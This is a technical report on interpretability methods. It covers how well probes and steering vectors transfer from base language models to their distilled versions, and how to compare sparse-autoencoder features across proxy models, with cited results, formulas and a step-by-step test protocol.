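Tsatsos ran the most direct test of probe transfer between base models and their DeepSeek distillations. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on each base model, then applied them unchanged to the same layer of its successors. The training data came from XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, which include a safe question about how to kill a Python process and its unsafe counterpart about how to kill a person. He sorted the prompts into eight groups and always tested a probe on a group left out of its training.

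His metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. He repeated the test on 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, which he never used for training.

He also measured how far distillation had rotated the "safety direction", the vector from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones.

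| Base model | XSTest AUC on the base | Change on the distilled model | OR-Bench AUC on the base | Change on the distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 0.747 | −0.010 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 0.669 | +0.042 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 0.702 | +0.011 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 0.840 | −0.015 | 30.5° |

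The probes worked about as well on the distilled models as on the base models, although the safety direction had rotated by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees. Results were similar for the instruction-tuned successors, where the direction rotated by 17.1 to 33.6 degrees and AUC on XSTest changed by −0.006 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC.

Some performance may still have been lost. For Llama on XSTest, the 95% interval for the change extends to −0.034, and Tsatsos warns that his intervals are too narrow because any two of his eight training sets share most of their prompts. The averages can also hide a large drop on one kind of prompt. When he fixed the Llama probe at layer 17 instead of choosing a layer for each test, the average change was −0.019, but AUC fell by 0.125 on prompts about historical events. The team should therefore score different kinds of correction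 separately, such as fixing an arithmetic slip and changing strategy.

Llama's gain of 0.042 on OR-Bench is less impressive than it looks because the base probe started at 0.669, barely better than a classifier that used only the words.

The study has other limits. All four distilled models come from the same recipe and have Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1 bases. Tsatsos ran the two 32-billion-parameter models in 4-bit precision. He labeled prompts by whether a well-behaved model should refuse them, not by whether these models did, and he did not test steering. His probes detect a property of a short prompt, whereas the team wants to detect something that happens thousands of tokens into the model's own output. Nobody has shown that a base-model probe for self-correction transfers to a distilled model as well as his probes did.

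### Why a 35-degree rotation does so little damage

AUC is a compressed scale near the top, so it helps to convert it into class separation. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in units of that width, is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. On the distilled Llama model, the transferred base probe had an AUC of 0.897. A new probe trained on the distilled model itself reached 0.930. The separations are

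$$d'_{\text{transferred}} = 1.414 \times 1.265 \approx 1.79, \qquad d'_{\text{own}} = 1.414 \times 1.476 \approx 2.09$$

so the transferred probe keeps $1.79 / 2.09 \approx 0.86$ of the available separation. Tsatsos reports 88%, because he calculated the ratio within each of his eight tests and then averaged.

Now compare this with what the rotation alone would predict. Suppose the two classes are round clouds of equal size, and the line between their centres turns by an angle $\varphi$ away from the probe's direction. Seen along the probe's direction, the centres move closer together by a factor of $\cos\varphi$ while the clouds stay as wide as before. The probe should then keep

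$$\cos 35.1^\circ \approx 0.82$$

of the separation. Cosines fall slowly at first, which is most of the explanation. A rotation of 35 degrees sounds large, but it costs only 18% of the separation, and a rotation of 60 degrees would cost half. The AUC scale shrinks the damage further. Keeping 82% of 2.09 gives a separation of 1.71, or an AUC of about 0.886, compared with 0.930 for the distilled model's own probe.

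The measured shares were all higher than the cosine, by 0.06 to 0.16 across the four families. One possible reason is that a probe responds only to movement along its own direction $w$, and a trained probe doesn't usually point exactly along the safety direction. If $w$ lies 30 degrees away from it, the safety direction can rotate around $w$, keeping that 30-degree angle, and end up as much as 60 degrees from where it started without changing its component along $w$. For Llama, though, the difference is 0.06 with an interval of ±0.19, so it may not be real.

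Distillation also rotates directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions the same way, from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A team that finds its "uncertainty" direction at 35 degrees to the original therefore can't conclude that distillation affected uncertainty in particular.

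Thresholds transfer less well than rankings. AUC doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount, but the number of prompts above a fixed cutoff does. At their default cutoff, the base probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled ones. If the team's probe is run on the private model, the developer will need labelled examples from that model to set a new cutoff.

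### Good probes can be poor steering directions

A team with a successful probe will be tempted to use it for steering as well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether that is wise in three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared a whole range of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

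Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes how the activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ points along $\Delta\mu$. When $\lambda$ is smaller, $w_\lambda$ gives less weight to dimensions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

The tilted directions were much better probes. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. But steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means, when both were adjusted to disturb unrelated text equally. The best sentiment probe steered about as well as the difference of means, so how much steering effect is lost depends on the concept.

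To see why this conflict arises, suppose the activations before a correction contain an uncertainty signal mixed with variation in the subject of the problem. A probe detects uncertainty better if it subtracts the subject. But steering along the same direction also pushes the model away from that subject, which doesn't help and may do harm.

Other work also finds a gap between what can be decoded from a model and what can be steered. In a study of medical question answering, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) finds no correlation between a probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question ($r = -0.002$). *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the activations but not aligned with the directions that affect the output, so steering along them has no effect. *Steerable but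 Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse, vectors that steer with over 90% accuracy but give incoherent words when projected onto the model's vocabulary.

### A distilled model that resisted steering

Liu and Sreedhar tested whether a probe direction could control two models derived from Llama-3.1-8B. They used their own questions, which are designed to elicit wrong answers through errors such as ignoring base rates. They took the direction from the activations just before the model starts writing, added it to the activations at a constant strength, and counted those wrong answers in three vulnerable categories.

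In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate rose steadily from 31% at $\alpha = +5$ to 69% at $\alpha = -5$, a range of 37.5 percentage points, and every answer stayed coherent. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same kind of intervention had almost no effect, though Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers, including the one where the probe performed best. At layer 31, the rate varied by only 5.0 points, with no stable trend. A linear probe could still decode the distinction in the distilled model.

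The distilled model had room to change, because it still often gave the tempting answer on base-rate and conjunction questions. It also responds to some kinds of steering. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) steered two DeepSeek-R1 distillations to backtrack and express uncertainty more or less often.

The steering may have failed because it was too weak for the distilled model. In additional tests that steered around the final answer, the model's predictions on the prompt hardly changed, so the lack of an effect there is not very informative. A direction taken before the model starts writing may also become less relevant during a long chain of reasoning. Liu and Sreedhar found that a linear classifier's ability to separate the cases changes along the way. They also steered with a probe direction, which Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest is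 often a poor choice. Liu and Sreedhar claim only that a fixed direction at this scale can fail in the distilled model, and they don't rule out stronger, better-timed or multi-layer interventions.

Their pair also differs from the team's, because the instruction-tuned model and the distilled model were trained separately from the same base. Distillation may have broken the link between the direction and the behaviour, or instruction tuning may have strengthened a link that was weak in the base model. Without the same test on the base model, we can't tell which explanation is right.

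### A base direction that works only after distillation

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied exactly the team's pair and behaviour. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solve 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked, meaning that it dropped one line of reasoning and tried another. They fed the same transcripts through the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded its activations at layer 10 shortly before each backtrack. The direction is the average of those activations minus the average over comparable positions in all the transcripts:

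$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar{h}_{\text{all}}$$

Positions 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence, worked best. The model has not yet written "Wait" at these positions, so the direction can't simply encode the presence of that word.

Adding this base-derived direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as a direction computed from the distilled model's own activations did. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so they are clearly related. (Raw cosines do need some caution: Tsatsos found that a few coordinates with very large values can dominate them.)

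Neither direction made the base model backtrack. So the base model represents something at layer 10 that precedes the distilled model's corrections, but only the distilled model's later layers turn it into backtracking. In the approximation above, $d$ is nearly the same in both models and $g$ is different.

A failed steering experiment on the base model is therefore weak evidence about the private model. If amplifying a direction in Llama-3.1-8B produces no corrections, the same direction may still produce them in the private model, because reasoning training may have connected it to the behaviour. Baek and Tegmark's failure to make a base model correct itself may have the same explanation. Steering the base model can also fail because the steering vector is weak. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* optimised its vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens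 instead of taking a difference of averages, because the directions that explain the most variation aren't necessarily the ones with causal effects.

Ward and colleagues found that steering with the average activation, amplifying the existing activation, or using directions for other kinds of sentence all had smaller effects than the base-derived direction. Random noise also had a smaller effect, though it still noticeably raised the frequency of "Wait". When they projected the base-derived direction onto the output vocabulary, it didn't directly favour words such as "wait", so a simple word bias is unlikely to explain the effect.

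The direction was a poor probe for backtracking, though, so a team that discarded directions that probe poorly would have missed it. It was active throughout the transcripts, sometimes without any backtracking, and some backtracking happened when it was inactive. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals behind backtracking.

The study covers only one model pair, and its main measure of backtracking is a keyword count. GPT-4o labeled 63% of the sentences caught by this count as backtracking without steering, and 48% at the highest strength tested, so the plotted effect probably overstates the real one somewhat.

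The recipe is useful to the team because it requires only transcripts from the reasoning model and activations from the base model. The team can compute a direction from the private model's transcripts in the same way and test it on the distilled proxy.

### How steering directions travel between related models

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer to improve a model's mathematics, then moved the vectors into related models. In the table, 1 means the transferred vectors help as much as the recipient's own, 0 means they don't help, and a negative value means they do harm.

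| From | To | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.34 |

In all three families tested, vectors transferred better from the base model to the instruction-tuned model than the other way around. That is encouraging for teams that want to use a base model's steering direction in its descendant, but the study includes no distilled models. The gains may also have shallow causes. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mainly made the model begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt recovered about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

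The distilled model may be the better source of a probe or direction if the model being studied was trained from it. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) computed a direction that suppresses reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and used it unchanged in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which was trained from that model with reinforcement learning. Reflection keywords fell from 35.1 to 14.5 per answer, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.6% to 81.2%. The drop in reflection is better evidence of transfer than the gain in accuracy, because some of that gain may come from answers that now finished within the 4,096-token limit.

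Between models of different widths, a direction needs a translation. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits a linear map between the activations of two models and uses it to move both probes and steering vectors between sizes of one family. The two kinds of direction need different treatment. If a matrix $M$ turns activations of model A into those of model B, a steering vector $d$ from A becomes $Md$ in B. A probe has to go through a map in the opposite direction. If $h_A \approx N h_B + c$, then

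$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (N h_B + c) = (N^\top w)^\top h_B + \text{constant}$$

so the probe for B is $N^\top w$. Using $Mw$ instead would generally give the wrong probe.

Sadeghi and Becker moved directions between their three model families in this way. The probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUC, while the difference of means kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Part of the probes' advantage comes from the AUC scale. Measured as $d'$, the probes kept 65% to 79%, which was still better than steering in 9 of the 12 cases. Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than the neutral text they were trained on. These models are less closely related than the team's proxies, so the exact figures don't apply to those proxies.

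### A transfer test, step by step

The team can first run the whole test from the base to the distilled Llama model, then give the developer the same code and directions to use on the private model.

1. *Build the directions.* Collect activations from before the corrections, and keep some transcripts aside for testing. Train a probe for reading and compute a difference of means for steering. Word matches alone are a weak guide to where corrections happen. When Zhuang and colleagues regenerated the text ten times from just before each of 541 such matches, the behaviour came back at least eight times in only 6.7% of cases. Keeping only those positions produced a better steering vector.

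2. *Match the layer.* Apply each direction at the layer and site where it was computed. Sinii and colleagues found that an early push had become nearly perpendicular to the steering vectors of later layers by the time it reached them, so a direction from layer 10 is not a substitute for one from layer 20. Ward and colleagues' best layer, 10 of 32, is a sensible place to start, with a few layers on each side. The last layers need suspicion even when they work, because a push there can simply favour particular words.

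3. *Test reading first.* Apply the probe unchanged and compare its AUC with that of a probe trained on the new model. If even the new probe fails, the property may not be linearly readable at that layer, and the failure says nothing about transfer.

4. *Set the scale.* The same $\alpha$ can be a shove in one model and a nudge in another, because activation lengths differ. Sadeghi and Becker scale the push to the length of the activation, $h' = h + a\lVert h\rVert d$, and try several values of $a$. They then compare directions at the same side effect,

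   $$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_a(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

   where $N$ is a set of unrelated sentences and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far steering moves the next-token predictions from $p_0$ to $p_a$. If $K$ is close to zero at every strength, the test has hardly touched the model and a null result means nothing.

5. *Check coherence and other skills.* Read a sample of the steered transcripts, since a model stuck repeating "Wait" will score very well on a keyword count. Have a person or another model judge whether each one really changes course. Test tasks that should not be affected as well. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), late-layer steering seemed to repair one kind of reasoning error but cut accuracy on entailment rules from 99.6% to 40.4%.

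6. *Compare with random directions.* Draw at least 19 and apply each at the same side effect. If the real direction is no better than a random one, it has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of them. This control matters for self-correction because a model that is already hesitating may give way to almost any push. Sadeghi and Becker saw random directions turn up to 9% of uncertain wrong answers into "I don't know", although their real direction managed 18% to 44%. Random directions are also an easy opponent, so add a few computed from unrelated labels, such as the start of a new paragraph.

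7. *Make sure a null result could have been positive.* In the distilled Llama model, first reproduce the effect of Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction with the same code. Use enough problems, too. With 200 per condition and a rate near 50%, the difference between two independent conditions has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a real change of that size would be easy to miss.

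## Measuring agreement between the two proxies

Two proxies agree about a feature if it responds to the same contrast in the same way in both models. A search through tens of thousands of features in two models will turn up coincidental matches, and a real feature may have no obvious counterpart in the other model's dictionary. The team with the private Llama subject therefore needs to set its comparison rules before it looks at the results.

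No published study seems to have used a base model and its distilled relative together as proxies for a third model. Chlenski and colleagues compared open and closed models one pair at a time and left SAE features to later work. Tsatsos had a base, a distilled and an instruction-tuned model in each family, but used them to test probes. Researchers have tested the methods in this procedure separately but have not validated the combination.

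### From texts to a frozen list

The team first decides which texts and token positions to use, and which positions to compare them with. Both proxies read the subject's transcripts as raw text. The positions of interest are the 8 to 13 tokens before each correction, the window that worked best for Ward and colleagues. The comparison positions should come from the same transcripts, at similar points in calculations that the subject didn't correct. If they came from other problems, a feature for difficult algebra could look like a correction feature in both proxies, because the subject corrects itself more often on difficult algebra.

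For each feature $i$ in each model, the team computes an effect size

$$e_i = \frac{\bar f_i(\text{before corrections}) - \bar f_i(\text{comparison positions})}{s_i}$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average strength and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of its strength in that model. Dividing by $s_i$ matters because activations may be longer in one proxy than in the other.

Next, the team splits the problems into halves A and B, keeping all transcripts of one problem together. It selects candidates using one proxy and half A only, for example the 64 features with the largest effects in the distilled model. At this stage, it also runs the token-insertion test from Ma and Liang and removes any feature that activates on a few typical words in ordinary text. The team then freezes the list and writes down the feature numbers, the expected signs and the rule for finding each feature in the other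 proxy before it measures the listed features in the base model on half B.

Without the split, noise alone would produce a list of features that appear to have strong effects. Suppose none of the 32,768 features in Llama Scope R1 had anything to do with corrections. The top 64 in one direction would still all lie about 2.9 standard errors or more above zero, because they are the top 0.2% of the random draws. On half B, their average effect would fall to about zero.

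Both proxies also process the same text, so a chance pattern in the text affects both. If half A happens to have many corrections in geometry problems, geometry features will stand out in both the base and the distilled model. Testing the second proxy on half B removes agreement of this kind. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, used the same safeguard when they compared dictionaries on two topics. They picked the ten features that contributed most to the difference on half of the documents, then measured those features on the other half, where they accounted for 17% of the difference.

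The team should repeat the whole procedure starting from the base model, because a list selected only on the distilled model would miss any feature that responds only in the base model.

### Three ways to set up the dictionaries

The simplest design applies one dictionary to both proxies. With Llama Scope on both, feature 825 is the same entry in each model, so the team doesn't need to match features across dictionaries. But OpenMOSS trained that dictionary on the base model, so it has no entries for features that distillation added, and its poorer fit to the distilled model can weaken a feature's readings there even where the model hasn't changed. The team can repeat the test with Llama Scope R1 on both models, which favors the distilled model instead. If a result holds in both tests, the choice of dictionary is much less likely to explain it.

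*Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, reports how badly a shared dictionary can fail. The researcher took nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, each trained from a different random seed, and applied one copy's dictionary to the others. From the second block onward, the reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. The researcher then fitted a rotation between the two models' activations $X_1$ and $X_2$,

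$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I}\ \lVert X_2 R - X_1 \rVert_F$$

and the same dictionary explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the rotated activations. (The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries.)

The team's proxies started from the same weights, so they shouldn't differ by an arbitrary rotation, but they may still differ by a smaller one. In one comparison between an early and a late checkpoint of the same Pythia model, rotation raised the variance explained from −0.86 to 0.73, though the researcher calls this the most dubious part of the work. Fitting a rotation takes little compute and is worth trying if the shared dictionary fits the distilled model poorly. But a good score afterwards is weak evidence that the features match. In the same post, random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a rotation can score well just by lining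 up the overall shape of the activations.

The next design gives each proxy its own dictionary. This is fairer to the distilled model, and both dictionaries already exist for the Llama pair. But feature 825 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 825 in the other, so the team has to match features. Differences in training text or settings between the dictionaries also get mixed up with differences between the models.

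A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one list of features for both models. Baek and Tegmark write the strengths as

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(A)}a^{(A)}(x) + W_{\text{enc}}^{(B)}a^{(B)}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

where $a^{(A)}$ and $a^{(B)}$ are the two models' activations on the same token. Troitskii and colleagues have already trained one on the team's pair, so the design is feasible, but it needs both models running throughout training. It also leaves no separate readings to compare, because the two models share one strength per token. The team can get rough ones by projecting each model's activations onto that model's own decoder vector, although such projections also pick up neighbouring features.

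I would start with the shared dictionary in both versions, since it needs no training, and use separate dictionaries to check whichever candidates survive.

### Matching features between dictionaries

The most common matching rule pairs each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best of 32,768 candidates would have a cosine of about 0.07, so a match at 0.7 is far above chance. Real dictionary directions cluster, which raises the chance level somewhat.

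Another rule ignores directions and compares when features are active. *Towards Universality* (2024) ran Pythia and Mamba, two models with different architectures, over the same million tokens and matched each Pythia feature $i$ to the Mamba feature with the most similar activity:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i - \mu_i)(v_j - \mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $v$ is a feature's strength across the tokens, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. This works even if one model's activations are a rotated version of the other's, as long as both models split text into the same tokens.

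Comparing features by their decoder directions and by when they are active can give opposite results. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical decoder directions but never be active together, or perpendicular directions but always be active together. They also define causal similarity, which compares how removing each feature changes the model's output. In a simplified case where the later layers act linearly, causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity, so features that are never active together can't be causally similar.

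The team's choice of matching rule determines how it counts feature drift. A feature that kept its direction but now activates in different places will match by direction but not by activity. Matching features by their activity on the transcripts also risks circularity, because it selects pairs that behave alike there, so it would be no surprise to find that they agree before corrections. It is safer to match by decoder direction, or by activity on ordinary web text, and keep the transcripts for the test.

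Taking the nearest match for each feature separately allows several features to claim the same counterpart. Optimal assignment prevents this by choosing the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos\!\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the optimal one-to-one matching between two dictionaries' features, but its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size. EleutherAI needed 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory to match 131,000 features. At that scaling, the team's 32,768 features would take minutes.

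One-to-one matching fails when one dictionary splits a feature that the other keeps whole. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore divide each feature's activity among several counterparts. In two dictionaries for a tiny story-writing model, 98.75% of the weight of one feature for words such as "mom" and "dad" went to a similar feature in the other dictionary, but that made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight, so the second feature covers most of what the first does and a good deal more. Looking at the top three or four matches for each candidate, instead of only the best, is a simple way to check for such cases.

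### Two dictionaries trained on the same model

Even two dictionaries for the same model often contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They matched encoder and decoder vectors separately by optimal assignment. They counted a feature as shared only if both assignments paired it with the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

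With 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% were shared. With 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, although EleutherAI's earlier write-up of that comparison gave 53%. The cosine similarities fell into two clear groups, close matches and poor ones, so the result doesn't depend much on the cutoff. Using nearest matches instead of optimal assignment made almost no difference.

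Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its assigned counterpart in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. The model was the same in both runs, so a missing counterpart in the base model's dictionary is poor evidence that the base model lacks the feature.

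This puts a low ceiling on the agreement the team can expect from separate dictionaries. If two dictionaries for the distilled model shared 30% of their features and the base and distilled dictionaries shared 25%, most of the mismatch would come from the dictionaries, and the models might hardly differ. The team can't assume the 30% applies to its own dictionaries, because Paulo and Belrose found more sharing in smaller dictionaries, in those that use fewer features per token, after longer training, and with ReLU rather than Top-K. The team's dictionaries are smaller than Paulo and Belrose's Llama dictionaries and cover the residual stream, so the team would have to train a second dictionary with another seed to find its own ceiling.

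The amount of training text also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In the table, "same counterpart" means that the encoder and decoder assignments agreed, and "shared" means that they agreed and also met the 0.7 cutoff.

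| Dictionary type | Training tokens | Same counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The small dictionaries often reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference did, so good fit scores for both proxies don't mean that their dictionaries contain the same features. The gap between the last two columns is also a reason to be careful with loose matching. One pair with the same counterpart and a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 paired a feature for medical words with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

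### Shared starting weights

Some published matches are probably too good because the dictionaries started from the same random weights. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in that suite had the same seed, and they think the positive results likely depend on the shared seed.

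The figures from Ghosh and colleagues may have the same problem. Two of the three matched pairs they print as examples have the same feature number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different weights. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports decoder cosines above 0.9 between models whose activations it finds to be randomly rotated relative to each other. After a random rotation in Pythia's 512 dimensions, the best matches should have cosines of only around 0.2. One possible explanation for the higher values is that the dictionaries started from the same weights.

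The team can test for this in a few lines of code by counting how many matched features have the same index in both dictionaries after optimal assignment. For unrelated dictionaries, the expected count is one across the whole dictionary. If the observed count is in the hundreds, the dictionaries probably started from the same initialization, and high decoder similarity may partly come from that rather than from training.

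### Proxies of different widths

Sometimes the only distilled model in the right family differs in size from the base model with the dictionary. Their decoder vectors then have different numbers of dimensions, so cosine similarity is undefined. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used the same linear maps to move whole dictionaries, as well as probes and steering vectors, between models. It is an early version of the NeurIPS 2025 paper *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

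The method needs one map in each direction. If $h_B \approx M h_A + c$ and $h_A \approx N h_B + c'$, a dictionary for model A becomes one for model B with

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}N, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}c' + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = M W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = M b_{\text{dec}} + c$$

In effect, the new dictionary maps B's activations into A's space, finds the features there, and maps the reconstruction back to B's space. Each feature keeps its number, so the team could use the new dictionary like the shared one described above.

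Translating activations between models loses a lot of information. When Chen, Merullo and colleagues mapped activations from Gemma-2-2B into Gemma-2-9B and let the larger model finish the computation, its loss rose by 39%. Mapping in the other direction raised the smaller model's loss by 8.3%. A dictionary moved to the 9B model left as much as 42% of the variance unexplained, partly because a dictionary from a narrow model can only detect features within a lower-dimensional subspace of the wider model's activation space. If a feature appears in the small proxy but not in the large one, the mapping may be the cause.

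They also measured transfer one feature at a time. For each token, they multiplied the feature's strength by how much its direction raises the score of the actual next token, then correlated these products between the two models. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning transferred either well or badly. A correction feature could belong to either kind, so the team should check its own candidates rather than rely on an average. All the experiments used general web text and model pairs from one family with a common tokeniser, so they don't show that a dictionary would still work if moved from Llama to Qwen.

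### Three scores

Once the features correspond, the team has two effect sizes for each of the $n$ features on its frozen list. Sign agreement is the share whose effects point the same way:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \mathrm{sign}(e_i^{\text{base}}) = \mathrm{sign}(e_i^{\text{distilled}})\,\}$$

If each sign were an independent coin flip, 64 features would give about 32 agreements with a standard deviation of 4, so 45 agreements would be clearly above chance. But features that respond to the same phrases rise and fall together, so 64 features may carry only as much information as 20 independent ones. The chance level may also differ from one half, because if most features happen to be stronger before corrections, most signs will agree whatever the features mean.

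Comparing only the sizes of the effects, without their signs, would be a mistake, because models can agree much more on size than on direction. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted sentences from prompts, the size of the internal response had a median squared correlation of 0.843 between open models. The median was 0.201 for how far the response pointed towards one answer or the other.

Rank correlation asks whether the features with the largest effects in one proxy also have the largest in the other. With $r_i$ the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks, and no ties,

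$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For 64 unrelated features, $\rho$ has a standard error of about 0.13, so values below roughly 0.25 are hard to distinguish from chance. A high $\rho$ is hard to reach with a frozen list, because all 64 features were near the top in one proxy and the differences between them are small. Adding a random sample of other active features widens the range.

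Top-k overlap uses a separate list from each proxy and counts the features on both. With lists of $k$ features from a dictionary of $N$, chance alone gives an expected overlap of $k^2/N$. For lists of 64 and a dictionary of 65,536 features, as in the case study of refusal in *Feature Drift*, that is

$$\frac{64^2}{65{,}536} \approx 0.06$$

The lists in that case study shared 5 features, about 80 times as many as expected by chance, so the overlap is very unlikely to be luck. The lists are still mostly different, though. Together they contain $64 + 64 - 5 = 123$ distinct features, so the Jaccard overlap, the shared features as a fraction of all those listed, is only $5/123 \approx 0.04$.

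The 80-fold figure assumes that every feature in the dictionary had an equal chance of making the list. Features that never activate on the prompts being compared couldn't have been on either list. The chance level should count only features that are active on the data:

| Features that could reach the lists | Overlap expected by chance | Reading of 5 shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 0.06 | 80 times chance |
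| 4,000 | 1.0 | 5 times chance |
| 500 | 8.2 | Below chance |

The last two rows are invented, but they show how much the answer can depend on a number that papers often leave out.

### The ceiling and the chance level

None of these scores means much without knowing the best and the worst that the data could produce. Chlenski and colleagues provide a useful model. They resampled the same measurements five times to estimate the highest agreement that noise allows, a squared correlation of at least 0.913, and shuffled the values to estimate the lowest, 0.175. Their median of 0.451 for sentence deletion is therefore at most 37% of the way from the floor to the ceiling:

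$$\frac{0.451 - 0.175}{0.913 - 0.175} \approx 0.37$$

The team can find its ceiling by splitting half B in two and correlating each proxy's effect sizes between the parts. If these correlations are 0.8 for the distilled model and 0.5 for the base, then even two models with identical true effects would correlate at only about

$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.63$$

when the team measures one on each part. An observed correlation of 0.45 looks mediocre beside 1 and fairly good beside 0.63. With separate dictionaries, the ceiling also has to include the mismatch between seeds.

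To estimate the agreement expected by chance, the team shuffles the labels "before a correction" and "comparison" within each transcript, using the same shuffle for both proxies, and reruns everything from the selection of candidates onward. It repeats this a few hundred times. The team reruns the matching because searching for the best counterpart creates some similarity by itself. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) handles the same issue in its test of whether two models' sparse features are independent, where the correlation is the highest that any reordering of the features can achieve.

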